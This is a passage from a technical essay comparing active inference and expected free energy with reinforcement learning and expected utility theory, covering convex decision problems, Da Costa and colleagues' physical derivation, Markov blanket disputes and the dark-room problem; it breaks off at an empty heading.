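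Over a long task, neither approach can capture aversion to spread in the total payoff if it scores each step separately, because that aversion depends on what the agent has already earned. Skalse and Abate mention an exception to their theorem on this point for tree-shaped environments, where each state can be reached by only one route and so records everything that came before. A reward designed for one such tree would not work in another environment.

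### Preferring a distribution

Expected free energy does express something that expected utility cannot, a preference for a particular spread of outcomes. Suppose an agent has a preferred probability of 0.7 for outcome A and 0.3 for outcome B, and sees clearly which one occurs. Its options score as follows:

| Option | Expected free energy |
|---|---|
| A for certain | 0.357 |
| B for certain | 1.204 |
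| A or B with equal probability | 0.087 |
| A with probability 0.7, otherwise B | 0 |

The agent prefers A to B, but it prefers the 70/30 lottery to either. No expected-utility maximiser has this preference, because the expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes and so can never be higher than the utility of the best outcome.

The preference violates the independence axiom. The agent prefers A to B, so under the axiom it should still prefer the first option if a fair coin toss decides whether each is replaced with A. The first option is then a certain A and the second is an even chance of A or B, but the agent prefers the even chance.

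How this affects behaviour depends on whether the agent's own random choices count towards the spread of outcomes. Suppose there is no lottery and the agent can only choose A or B. If it always takes the option with the lower score, as in the algorithm Da Costa and colleagues describe, it always chooses A. Researchers can also let the agent sample options with probability proportional to e^(−G), for instance when they model behavioural data, and it then chooses A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. This spread comes from the rule for choosing actions, since A and B each have only one possible outcome.

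Violating independence can expose an agent to repeated fees. When the 70/30 lottery is over, the agent has either A or B for certain, and in both cases it would rather have a new lottery. Someone could therefore keep selling it lotteries, each for a fee worth 0.1 nats. *On The Independence Axiom* argues that dropping the axiom does not make an agent irrational or exploitable. It draws partly on updateless decision theory, which studies agents that act on the policy they would have chosen in advance. An agent that planned to accept the result of one lottery, and kept to its plan, would pay only once. But a standard active inference agent makes a new plan at each step from its present belief, so it lacks this protection unless its preferences also depend on how it reached the outcome.

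The best argument for preferring a lottery to any of its outcomes is fairness. A parent with one ticket and two equally deserving children may think that tossing a coin is better than giving the ticket to either child outright. A defender of expected utility can reconcile this preference with the axioms by describing the outcomes more fully, so that winning the ticket in a fair toss differs from receiving it as the favourite. However, a theorist who may always redefine the outcomes can make almost any choice look consistent.

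Hedging is a weaker argument. A farmer who plants half a field with a crop that grows well in rain and half with one that grows well in sun is protected whatever the weather. A concave utility explains this choice. Tossing a coin to choose one crop for the whole field makes the outcome more varied but doesn't protect the farmer.

Variety over time does not require a lottery either. If a robot should spend 70% of its visits in room A and 30% in room B, it can go to A seven times and to B three times. A reward function that depends on earlier visits can reward exactly this pattern. After a single visit, though, the robot has been in only one room, so the result cannot match a 70/30 split. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds a significant mismatch between objectives defined over infinitely many trials and those defined over the limited number an agent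 gets in practice. If we score how far the realised split is from the target after one visit, A gets 0.357 and B gets 1.204, where lower is better. A 70/30 lottery averages 0.611, which is worse than choosing A for certain.

### Very strong preferences

Like curiosity, the attraction to variety fades as the preference scale λ increases, because λ multiplies only the reward. Multiplying the log-preferences by ten changes the 70/30 split in the example to about 99.98/0.02.

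As λ grows without limit, the preference distribution concentrates on the states with the highest reward. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) prove that in this limit the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. The proof follows the agent's choices as λ increases, because at the limit itself any plan that might miss a best state would have infinite risk.

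This result covers fixed sequences of actions. A reward maximiser can do better by letting its later actions depend on what happens, and the two kinds of active inference differ in that setting. Standard active inference weights each first action by the sum of e^(−G) over all the fixed sequences that begin with it, and takes the action with the highest weight. Da Costa and colleagues prove that this maximises reward when the agent plans one step ahead, but the guarantee does not extend to longer horizons.

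The scheme can fail even when nothing is hidden. Suppose that door X leads to a red or a green room with equal probability. The left box holds a reward of 1 in the red room, and the right box does in the green room. The other boxes are empty. Door Y leads to a room where each box holds a reward of 0.6. Every fixed sequence of actions through X has an expected reward of 0.5, so a standard agent with very strong preferences chooses Y. An agent that opens X and then chooses a box based on the room's colour always gets 1.

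The recursive scheme, sophisticated inference, chooses X. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in the limit, it maximises reward over any finite horizon because it becomes the same as backward induction. This method works out the best last action in every possible situation, then the best action before that, and so on. The theorem assumes that the agent already knows the rewards and the transition probabilities. For the theorem to hold in a partially observed world, the agent must also infer the hidden state exactly, which the published version of sophisticated inference generally does not do.

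If several actions give the same expected reward, an agent minimising expected free energy prefers the one with the most entropy, however large λ is. In the fully observed choice between a sure 0 and a fair gamble, it therefore takes the gamble. Da Costa and colleagues describe this preference for entropy as keeping options open. That description fits an agent that goes to a junction from which it can reach many places, but it fits the gamble less well, since a coin toss adds uncertainty without giving the agent anything to choose.

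### Convex decision problems

At an ordinary value of λ, an agent that prefers a spread of outcomes may have to act at random. Reinforcement learning theorists study such objectives as convex MDPs. They describe a policy by its occupancy, which is how often each state-action pair occurs under that policy. The expected return is linear in the occupancy because it is the sum of each pair's reward multiplied by its frequency. In a convex MDP, the agent instead minimises a convex function of the occupancy, such as the KL divergence of the occupancy from a target distribution.

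*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves that no fixed reward can replace some of these functions. For any fixed Markov reward, at least one optimal policy is deterministic, but some convex objectives can be minimised only by a policy that randomises. Suppose an agent can go to room A or room B and should choose A with probability 0.7. If one room has a higher reward, always going to that room is best. If the rewards are equal, the 70/30 policy is optimal, but so is every other policy.

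Milosevic and colleagues prove that minimising expected free energy is a convex MDP of this kind, as long as the agent's model stays fixed and its policy can respond to the state it reaches. The one nonlinear term, the entropy of the predicted states, makes the reward for reaching a state depend on the current policy. When observations are free of noise, this reward is

reward = log-preference − log(current probability of the state) − 1

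A state loses value as the policy visits it more often. In the example with two rooms, leaving out the −1 that applies to both, the rewards are:

| Current chance of A and B | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.336 | −0.511 |
| 90% and 10% | −0.251 | 1.099 |
| 70% and 30% | 0 | 0 |

If the agent visits A too rarely, A has the higher reward, and if it visits A too often, B does. At 70/30 the rewards are equal and the policy stops changing. An agent that simply maximised the current reward would swing between the two rooms. Milosevic and colleagues instead use an algorithm that multiplies the probability of each action by an exponential function of its estimated value, recalculates the rewards and repeats. In this one-step example it moves from 50/50 to 70/30 in a single round. For longer tasks, they prove that the gap to the lowest possible expected free energy shrinks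 at least as fast as one over the number of rounds.

Zahavy and colleagues had already given a more general method. They treat the problem as a game in which one player sets the rewards and the other uses a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to maximise them. After each round, the first player changes the rewards in response to the occupancy so far. An equal mixture of the policies from all the rounds approaches the solution, even if no single policy is right. In the two-room example, the agent might go only to A in about seven rounds out of ten and only to B in the others. The same method covers imitating an expert, learning under constraints and exploring without a goal. One practical difficulty is that setting the rewards depends on how often the agent visits each state, which must usually be estimated from samples.

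Supporters of active inference can conclude from this that expected free energy, in this form, is not the expected sum of any fixed reward on states and actions. Its optimal policy may be random, which a fixed reward never requires. Supporters of reinforcement learning can reply that the objective belongs to a class they already study, and that their standard algorithms can minimise it if the reward changes with the policy.

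The recursive scheme in the theorem on strong preferences is closer still to ordinary reinforcement learning. It scores each action by the KL divergence of that action's outcome distribution from the preferred distribution. In a known, fully observed world, this divergence is a fixed number for each state and action, so its negative is an ordinary Markov reward. An agent using this scheme gives the best score to a ready-made 70/30 lottery, but if it has to choose between A and B, it always chooses A. Only the version that scores the overall frequency of each state, as Milosevic and colleagues' does, gives the agent a reason to randomise. The recursive scheme's reward also depends on the transition probabilities, so a designer who specified it in advance would have to change it whenever those probabilities changed.

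Milosevic and colleagues tested their algorithm on small grids. On a five-by-five grid with a goal, it reached a lower expected free energy than ordinary gradient descent or a reinforcement learning method with an entropy bonus. It planned visits across the grid, while the reinforcement learning agent took a direct path to the goal. The objective favours this spread, but a designer who only wanted the agent to reach the goal would prefer the direct path.

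Another test put the agent on a slippery ten-by-ten grid, where it had to learn what its actions did. Over five runs, the new algorithm learned an accurate model faster than gradient descent, active inference planners that looked fewer steps ahead, or an agent that only maximised reward. But every outcome was equally preferred, so the reward maximiser had nothing to pursue, and the test did not include a reinforcement learning agent with a curiosity bonus.

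The convergence guarantee also does not apply when the agent updates its model between rounds of planning. Each new policy produces new data, which change the model and therefore the next planning problem. Under a smoothness assumption, Milosevic and colleagues prove that there is a policy at which this cycle would settle, but they do not prove that a learning agent will reach it.

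## Whether expected free energy is the more fundamental account

One could accept that reward planners seek information and that a concave utility handles gambles better, and still hold that active inference is the more fundamental theory. Reinforcement learning assumes that agents maximise reward, whereas Da Costa and colleagues derive expected free energy from assumptions about how physical agents interact with the world. How much their short proof supports depends mainly on what its symbols represent.

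### The derivation

The proof treats an agent and its surroundings as one stochastic process, a system that changes over time partly at random. Each complete history has a probability P. The proof assumes that the possible histories can be listed one by one, which is true when a finite system runs for a finite number of steps. Da Costa and colleagues expect the result to extend to continuous systems but leave that for later work.

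They then divide the system's states into three groups. External states, s, belong to the surroundings. Observed states, o, belong to the agent but lie outside its control, like the surfaces of a person's eyes and skin. Autonomous states, a, are the ones the agent controls, such as its muscles and nervous system. A decision is a future path of the autonomous states.

The crucial assumption is that the agent is "precise", meaning that the path of the external states determines everything the agent observes and does. Da Costa and colleagues argue that this holds for anything that obeys classical mechanics, provided the description of the surroundings is detailed enough. In their view, precision is what separates people from small particles jostled by heat.

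The rest is algebra. Every probability below is conditional on the agent's past, which the notation leaves out. By the definition of conditional probability,

−log P(a) = E[log P(s, o | a) − log P(s, o, a)]

where E averages over the external and observed paths that accompany the decision a. Splitting the two joint probabilities gives

−log P(a) = E[log P(s | a) − log P(s, o)] + E[log P(o | s, a) − log P(a | s, o)]

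For a precise agent, the external path fixes both the observations and the actions. The two probabilities in the second average are therefore 1, their logarithms are 0, and the average vanishes. This leaves

−log P(a) = E[log P(s | a) − log P(s, o)]

The right-hand side has the form of expected free energy, with P(s | a) as the prediction and P(s, o) as the preference distribution. The left-hand side is the improbability of the action. So the agent is more likely to take actions with lower expected free energy.

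### Preferences as statistics

In this identity, P(s, o) is the probability of each combination of external and observed paths, averaged over whatever the agent might do. Da Costa and colleagues interpret it as the agent's preferences, but the proof doesn't show that the agent wants the more probable paths.

Suppose a commuter takes an umbrella exactly when it rains, which it does on 30% of mornings. The improbability of taking the umbrella is −log 0.3 = 1.204 nats. When she takes it, rain is certain, so the divergence of the "prediction" from the "preference" is also log(1/0.3) = 1.204 nats. The identity holds, but her "preference" for 30% rain and 70% dry weather is just the local climate. If she moved to a desert where it rained on 1% of mornings, her "preference" for dry weather would rise to 99%, although her goal of keeping her clothes dry would not have changed.

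The example also shows that P(s | a) need not describe what an action causes. Carrying an umbrella is good evidence of rain but doesn't cause it. A planner has to know what would happen if it took the umbrella, and the identity contains no quantity that represents this.

Simulated active inference agents work in the opposite direction, starting from a preference distribution that a designer writes down and the program uses to score plans. The agent's behaviour may not reproduce that distribution. For example, suppose an agent has a preferred probability of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and can choose A, B or an even lottery between them. If it samples its options in proportion to e^(−G), it ends up with A about 60% of the time. Its preferences therefore differ from the statistics of its behaviour, so the proof does not cover it.

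Da Costa and colleagues also say that they do not consider the agent's mental representations. P is the true probability of events in the world, not the agent's model of them. The derivation therefore does not show that a brain contains a generative model, or that anything inside the agent computes expected free energy.

### Whether agents are precise

Wei regards it as an open question whether real environments satisfy the precise agent assumption. Friston and colleagues anticipate one version of this doubt, that neurons are noisy, and reply that the noise averages out across thousands of neurons. They compare studying one neuron to understand a brain to studying one molecule to understand a fluid.

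This is a good answer for noise that averages out, but some noise determines what an agent does. A person may toss a coin to choose a restaurant, and many learning algorithms sometimes take random actions. Such an agent is precise only if we count the coin or random number generator as part of its surroundings and describe those surroundings in enough detail to determine every result.

Adding this detail removes the ambiguity term. If the external path determines every observation, the entropy of the observations given that path is zero. P(s, o) is then the same as P(s), and the identity reduces to

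−log P(a) = KL(P(s | a) ‖ P(s))

which is the risk alone. The proof is therefore just as much a derivation of KL control, the form of control as inference that ignores ambiguity.

Friston and colleagues' earlier derivation needs only a weaker condition, that actions and observations determine each other once the external path is known. This allows for a noisy sensor if the agent's response records each reading. Suppose a coin is hidden on the left or the right with equal probability, and an agent goes left or right according to a sensor that is correct 80% of the time. It goes left half the time, so the improbability of going left is 0.693 nats. The score for going left splits as follows:

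| Sensor and description | Risk | Ambiguity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Right 80% of the time, errors left out of the external states | 0.193 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| Right 80% of the time, errors included in the external states | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

Ambiguity's share of the score depends on how finely one describes the surroundings. A better sensor does not lower the total, which depends only on how often the agent goes left. Simulated agents do choose better sensors because these reduce ambiguity, and any agent that does so needs a further explanation.

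Even the weaker condition fails if the agent ignores the 80% sensor and always goes left. The improbability of going left is then 0, but the score is 0.500, because the readings are still noisy and the action no longer reveals them. A more natural condition is that the external states and the observations together determine the action. Only log P(a | s, o) then drops out, which leaves

−log P(a) = E[log P(s, o | a) − log P(s, o)]

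This gives 0, as it should. It is also the free energy of the expected future, the rival objective that equals expected free energy minus the ambiguity. So the argument from physics does not uniquely support expected free energy, and under the most natural of the three conditions it favours the rival.

### Disputes over the free energy principle

The 2024 derivation avoids the most disputed part of the free energy principle, the Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a statistical boundary between the inside of a system and the outside. Once the state of the boundary is known, the inside carries no further information about the outside. In the free energy principle, blankets support the stronger claim that the internal states of a persisting system can be read as beliefs about its surroundings.

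*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) challenged the principle's mathematics. Friston and his colleague Thomas Parr had commented on an earlier version. Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley followed with *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021). According to Pearson's *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (2026), they studied weakly coupled linear systems and found that Markov blankets arise only when the connections between the parts are suitably sparse.

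In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) reply that Aguilera and colleagues misinterpret surprise and variational free energy, especially their gradients and minima. They also credit the critique with improving researchers' understanding of the principle. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) concedes more, accepting that two of the disputed derivations are largely correct and that the usual state-based formulation does not suit certain simple systems. He conjectures that a formulation based on whole paths would restore the principle's explanatory power. The 2024 derivation does use paths, but it is general because it includes no claims about beliefs.

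Other critics objected that flames and organisms have moving boundaries and exchange matter with their surroundings. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) argues that many such objections come from treating blankets as static. It offers a mathematical framework and numerical demonstrations for objects with moving boundaries, and says that these resolve the debate empirically. The framework and demonstrations answer the objection that the method cannot handle such objects, but researchers still have to test case by case whether a given boundary separates inside from outside.

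Pearson carried out a test of this kind in October 2026. He simulated two chemicals that react and spread across a surface, forming spots that grow, divide, compete for material and die. He then measured how much the chemical concentration inside a spot reveals about the concentration just outside, first with no knowledge of the boundary and then with it:

| What is known about the boundary | Shared information between inside and outside (nats) |
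|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 |
| Concentrations at the boundary | 0.061 |
| Flow of both chemicals across it | 0.130 |

If the flow were a blanket, knowing it would bring the figure close to zero. Knowing it raises the figure instead, because the flow depends on the difference between the two sides, and anyone who knows that difference can work out one side from the other.

Pearson did find that a band of the surrounding field about as thick as the spot's radius works as a Markov blanket. Once the band's state is known, the inside shares less than 0.01 nats of information with whatever lies beyond it. But an even thinner band does the same for a disk placed where there is no spot. Pearson concludes that this kind of separation comes from the short range of diffusion and is no evidence of inference. His simulation covers one chemical system in one regime, and its dynamics are deterministic,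 whereas Friston's construction assumes noise. The result is a counterexample to the idea that every lifelike object has a thin Markov blanket, but it does not rule out blankets in other systems.

He also fitted a variational free energy to the spots. Averaged over 689 divisions, it rose as a spot approached division and fell afterwards, as one might hope to see in a living thing. But the equations that govern the chemicals contain no beliefs, and a simple measure of how far a spot departs from the average shape followed almost the same curve. Pearson comments that "a fit counts only if it could have failed were the hypothesis false".

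The same concern lies behind the charge that the free energy principle is unfalsifiable. Friston and colleagues claim falsifiability only for specific generative models. They compare the free energy principle to the principle of least action in physics, which is not a guide to throwing a ball but provides what is needed to simulate a particular throw.

This defends the principle as a method of description, but it also limits what a model's success can prove. If an active inference model predicts a rat's choices well, the result supports only that model, with its particular preferences and beliefs. A reward model of the same rat should be judged by the same standard, and deriving either model from a general principle does not make its predictions any better.

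### Rewriting each account as the other

Da Costa and colleagues call active inference universal because it can redescribe any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions. Kuhn uses the term "subsumption thesis" for the broader claim that active inference contains expected utility theory as an edge case. He points out that this matters a great deal to economists, since the standard theory of welfare aggregates individuals who maximise expected utility.

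The universality claim follows from the identity. To rewrite an agent in this form, one records how the agent and its surroundings behave and labels the overall statistics as preferences. The same procedure works for a thermostat or a stone rolling down a hill.

The four-cell maze shows how little such a rewriting may predict. The reward planner always visits the lamp room before choosing an arm, so the preference distribution recorded from its behaviour gives zero probability to runs that skip it. Suppose someone replaces the lamp with one that is right only 60% of the time. The detour is now worth 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, while going straight to an arm is still worth 0.4. The reward function, 1 for food and −0.1 for each move, correctly predicts that the planner will skip the lamp room. The recorded preferences predict another visit, because any plan without one has infinite risk.

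A researcher could record new preferences in the new maze, but would have to do so after every change. Or they could assume that the agent has the same preferences for food and short routes in every maze. That would be a real hypothesis about the agent, but the universality result doesn't guarantee that it will fit the agent's behaviour.

Conversely, the standard active inference agent can be rewritten as a reward maximiser. In Wei's version, the agent's states are beliefs and its reward is pragmatic value plus information gain. He proves that a policy that chooses actions from the current belief and the time step can achieve the same expected free energy as the best sequence of actions. This rewriting is more informative than the recorded preferences, because the formula for the reward stays the same when the maze changes. A trivial rewriting is also possible, in which the agent is rewarded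 for doing whatever it already does.

Each account can be rewritten in the other's terms, so rewriting cannot show which is more fundamental. It does provide a common notation, and Da Costa and colleagues reasonably recommend active inference partly as a tool for comparing the assumptions of more specific models. But if a framework fits almost any behaviour, its fit to a particular agent is not evidence about that agent. Evidence has to come from a more specific account that is much shorter than a list of everything the agent did and still predicts the agent's choices when its surroundings change.

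### Utility as code length

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, a 2021 essay by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives a more informative equivalence. An efficient code gives shorter code words to more probable outcomes, so an outcome x with probability m(x) gets a code word of length −log m(x). Suppose we build the code from a utility function u by making m(x) proportional to e to the power u(x). The code word for x then has length −u(x) plus a constant. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore also minimises the average length of a description of the world in this code.

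For an action that leads to outcomes with distribution q, the average length has two parts:

average length = KL(q ‖ m) + H(q)

A utility maximiser thus makes the world both resemble the model m and become more predictable. Active inference calls the divergence from m risk, so an agent that minimises only risk leaves out the entropy H(q), which a utility maximiser also minimises. Suppose again that the preferred probabilities are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Getting A with certainty has an average length of 0.357 nats, all of it divergence. A 70/30 lottery has an average length of 0.611 nats, all of it entropy. The utility maximiser chooses A because its average length is shorter, and the agent that minimises risk chooses the lottery because its divergence is zero.

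When preferences are over observations, expected free energy is the average code length of the observations minus the information gain. The equivalence therefore covers only the first term, the pragmatic part. It holds whenever the values of e^u(x) have a finite sum, and one can use it to represent a goal as a probability distribution without adopting anything else from active inference.

### A price on deliberation

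Kuhn reaches a similar objective from economics. He starts from information-theoretic bounded rationality, a theory that Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun developed to describe agents for whom thinking is costly. Such an agent has a default distribution p₀ and pays for every departure from it. It chooses a distribution q to maximise

expected utility − (1/β) × KL(q ‖ p₀)

where 1/β is the price of each nat of deliberation. The best q is proportional to p₀ multiplied by e to the power βU.

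Suppose a diner is choosing between two dishes with utilities 1 and 0, and by default would pick each with equal probability. If β is 1, the best compromise is to pick the better dish 73% of the time. If β is 5, so that thinking is penalised a fifth as much, the figure rises to 99.3%. The diner's choices approach perfect utility maximisation as β grows without limit, and the default as β falls to zero.

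Kuhn applies the same formula to the states that an action leads to. He treats the best distribution of states, written P\*, as a goal and looks for the action whose outcomes come closest to it. Replacing the utility with its expression in terms of P\* turns the objective into

constant − (1/β) × KL(q ‖ P\*)

The bounded utility maximiser minimises the divergence from P\*, which is the risk term in expected free energy. In a fully observed problem, risk is the only term, so the active inference agent makes the same choices.

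Kuhn's bridge depends on the default, and therefore P\*, being the same for every action. If the default for each action were the outcomes that action normally brings, there would be no departure to penalise and the agent would maximise expected utility. The common default also changes what the penalty means. The diner incurs a penalty for thinking harder about what to order. In Kuhn's version, an action whose outcome is certain can incur a large penalty because that outcome is far from the default, even if choosing the action takes no thought.

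With hidden states, Kuhn applies the cost to states and observations together. The bounded agent then minimises

G − ambiguity

This is again the free energy of the expected future, which lacks the ambiguity term that penalises noisy observations. Kuhn describes the bounded agent as keeping its options open. The same objective therefore follows from both a theory of bounded agents and the physical derivation under its more natural condition, but the ambiguity term needs some other justification.

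The two agents also need the same preferences. With β equal to 1, they have them only if utility is a rising linear function of reward, or if active inference allows different agents to have different utility functions. Kuhn concludes that active inference can subsume simple reward maximisation, with exact inference where states are hidden, but not expected utility theory as economists use it. He still thinks expected utility cannot match active inference's grounding in first principles, but adds that researchers have not settled which objective follows from those principles. That uncertainty weakens his argument, because principles that lead equally well to several objectives give little reason to prefer one.

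### Goals in conflict

Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that neither account is satisfactory. Expected utility theory begins with an agent that already has beliefs and goals. Ngo finds active inference attractive because it explains how an agent forms them. He describes goals as beliefs so rigid that when observations contradict them, the agent can change the world more easily than it can change its mind.

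Ngo regards expected utility maximisation as a special case of active inference, in which each outcome's utility is the logarithm of its probability. Wentworth's equivalence uses the same step. The claim is right as a matter of notation, but Ngo sets aside the value of information, which is the term the two accounts disagree about.

Ngo's main objection is that active inference has no account of how the goals within one agent compete. Game theory describes how separate utility maximisers bargain with or deceive one another, and he expects a good theory of agency to apply in the same way to the parts of a mind, to people and to countries. Active inference usually averages conflicting predictions, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Suppose one part of a person predicts going to bed at ten and another at midnight. If both are equally confident, the compromise is eleven. If the first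 part claims nine times the precision of the second, bedtime moves to 10:12, so a part that wanted its way would have a reason to exaggerate its precision.

Ngo proposes to treat an agent as a coalition whose members bet on predictions in a market, bid for the right to carry out plans and vote on values. This is a research programme, not yet a theory. He says he is confused about how minimising expected free energy works, and he only suspects that it rewards exaggeration. The suspicion is justified only if the agent's parts have something to gain from exaggerating. In a standard active inference model, every part changes to reduce the same free energy, and exaggerated confidence raises it. Parts with their own interests would have to come from something else, such as a learning process that strengthens whichever part last prevailed.

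Ngo also finds expected utility theory inflexible about conflict. If Alice and Bob merge into one agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, and each values cake in proportion to the amount, the new agent gives all the cake to whoever has the larger weight. With equal weights, it is indifferent to how the cake is divided. This result depends on their utilities being proportional to the amount of cake. If each values cake by the square root of the amount, equal weights lead to an equal split. But the merged agent still has to find out what Alice and Bob want, and either of them could get more cake by overstating how much they like it.

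## Goals as rewards and goals as beliefs

Ngo describes a goal as a belief too rigid to revise, which takes literally active inference's treatment of goals as beliefs. This treatment is the biggest difference between the two accounts. Active inference represents a goal as a probability distribution, so wanting an outcome is formally the same as expecting it. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) quotes a definition from the active inference literature in which desired outcomes are "those that an agent believes, a priori, it will obtain".

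### From rewards to probabilities

A reward r(o) for an outcome o becomes a preferred probability through the formula

log p̃(o) = λr(o) − log Z

where λ is the preference scale and Z is the sum of e^(λr(o)) over all the possible outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If food has a reward of 1, an empty arm has a reward of 0 and λ is 1, food gets a preferred probability of 0.731. If λ is 5, it gets 0.993. Adding 10 to both rewards changes neither figure, because Z absorbs the constant. The formula also works backwards, so any preference distribution without zeros yields a reward function. For this reason *Active inference: demystified and compared* says of the contrast between the two, "In one sense, this is a false distinction". Researchers who apply active inference to standard reinforcement learning tasks often take a shortcut. They include the reward among the agent's observations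 and make high rewards the preferred ones.

The formula doesn't determine what the agent expects in the ordinary sense. At the start of the four-cell maze, the agent thinks each arm has a 50% chance of holding food, whatever the value of λ. The preferred probability of food doesn't directly measure how much the agent wants it, either, because only the ratios between preferred probabilities reflect the rewards. If the designer adds a second kind of food, also worth 1, to the list of outcomes, the preferred probability of the first kind falls from 0.731 to 0.422 with λ at 1, although the agent likes it as much as before.

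### The dark room

Some have objected that a creature avoiding surprise should stay in a dark room. Friston's early answer was that hunger would eventually surprise it. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss a more general answer in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark).

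Friston points out that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as on its sensations. The signals in a dark room have almost no entropy, but they still surprise an agent whose model gives darkness a low probability. Suppose a surface animal's model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and divides the rest equally among eight daylight scenes. A cave animal's model gives darkness 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 among the same scenes. Their average surprise, in nats, is then:

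| Place | Entropy of the signals | Surprise for the surface animal | Surprise for the cave animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 | 4.605 | 0.010 |
| Outdoors, with eight equally likely scenes | 2.079 | 2.089 | 6.685 |

The surface animal lowers its surprise by leaving the room, even though the outdoors is less predictable, and the cave animal lowers its surprise by staying. Friston adds that animals adapted to caves exist.

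Thornton thinks this answer leaves the principle with little content. An agent that knows only the statistics of its raw sensations should sit in the dark, while an agent that may have any model could do anything and still count as avoiding surprise. He imagines four robots that film a football match. All minimise surprise, but they calculate probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view, and another does nothing. A third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag, whose pattern suits its model. The fourth recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

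Friston replies that only one of these robots would have the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution or a designer would select it. Clark objects that many animals live in the same wood, adapted to it in different ways, and that the comparison requires first specifying a niche and a time period. The table supports Clark's objection. The cave animal has a far lower average surprise in its home environment than the surface animal has in its own, but this doesn't make it better adapted.

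Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, develop the objection further against predictive processing, a family of theories on which the mind's core aim is to minimise prediction errors. They reject the answer about hunger, citing the philosopher Colin Klein's point that someone lying in the dark could accurately predict that they will get hungrier and then die. They accept that an agent will leave if it predicts that it does not linger in dark rooms. But if people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds, then no behaviour could count against the theory. Sun and Firestone compare this with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. The linguist Noam Chomsky replied that such explanations are either false or empty.

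Supporters of predictive processing gave two answers. *Controlled Optimism* (Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, 2020) argues that agents make optimistic predictions, for instance that they will be well fed, and act to make them come true. Sun and Firestone's reply, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, imagines adding a nutrient drip and a thermostat to the room. These would fulfil every prediction about the body, yet few people would stay. If the optimistic predictions also include seeing friends and going on hikes, they are just a list of what the agent wants.

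*Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) gives the other answer, that minimising expected free energy over the long term produces curious actions that lead out of dark rooms. Sun and Firestone ask how long the long term is. They also point out that people replay songs they already know, and that a terminally ill patient may finally take an exciting trip with little time left to use what they learn. The answer works while an agent still has something to learn outside, but information gain about a stable world runs out, and then only the agent's preferences keep it out of dark rooms.

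An agent with suitable preferences leaves the dark room, so the dark room is not a counterexample to active inference. It does count against the stronger claim that avoiding surprise explains what creatures want. Reward-based explanations can be just as circular. Either explanation is informative only when researchers can establish the preferences independently of the behaviour, for example by measuring the blood sugar level at which an animal starts to look for food and using it to predict when the animal will leave a new shelter.

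### Wanting without expecting

Another objection is that people often want things they don't expect and expect things they don't want. Steven Byrnes, in *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle*, calls this obvious common sense and says it seems deeply incompatible with the foundation of active inference. Sun and Firestone give the example of someone who predicts that they will drink too much on a night out and asks friends to watch them. If a prediction worked as a desire, this one should make the person drink more.

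Yon and colleagues explain the difference by direction of fit. A belief should change to fit the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world changes to fit it. In predictive accounts of movement, a single state has to act as both belief and desire. A person reaches for a mug by predicting that their hand is already there, and reflexes then move the hand until the prediction is true. The prediction needs a high precision, or weight, compared with the sensory evidence. Otherwise the person would conclude that the hand hasn't moved.

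Suppose the mug is 30 cm away and the brain estimates the hand's position as a weighted average of the prediction and the evidence. If the prediction has 90% of the weight, the brain estimates that the hand is 27 cm closer to the mug before it has moved. If the prediction has 10%, the estimate is a more accurate 3 cm, but the prediction does little to start a movement. Yon and colleagues call this trade-off zero-sum. They argue that it is hard to reconcile with evidence that people monitor their hands as they reach and correct for unexpected disturbances. They also cite drug addiction, in which people can feel a strong compulsion to take a substance they expect to be unrewarding.

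Byrnes also argues that predicting and acting require different learning algorithms. After a failed prediction, an agent can observe what it should have predicted, but after a failed action it can't observe which action would have worked. He concludes that the brain must use at least partly different systems for the two, and that describing both with a single equation hides this. The argument is strongest for an agent that learns by trial and error. An agent with a good model can calculate what its other actions would have done, although it still has to acquire the model.

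In *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) accept that the mathematics of active inference has no term for desire, but deny that this conflicts with the everyday practice of explaining actions by beliefs, desires and intentions. They argue this partly by distinguishing between different formulations of active inference.

The formulation matters because the account of reaching uses one state, whereas expected free energy compares two distributions, the prediction and the preference. Suppose the person going out predicts with probability 0.8 that they will drink too much, and gives this outcome a preferred probability of 0.05. The risk is 1.906 nats. If leaving most of their cash at home would reduce the predicted probability to 0.3, the risk would fall to 0.324, so they leave the cash behind. The formula can therefore represent someone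 who wants to stay sober but doesn't expect to.

This answers Byrnes's objection for models that plan, but it gives up the idea that a goal is a kind of expectation. The preference distribution is a desire written as a probability distribution, and it does not predict anything. Yon and colleagues had suggested that models with separate predictions about the world and about possible actions might restore the distinction between beliefs and desires. They would welcome this, but say that the hoped-for unification of mind and nature through error minimisation would then be only partial.

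### Wishful thinking in planning

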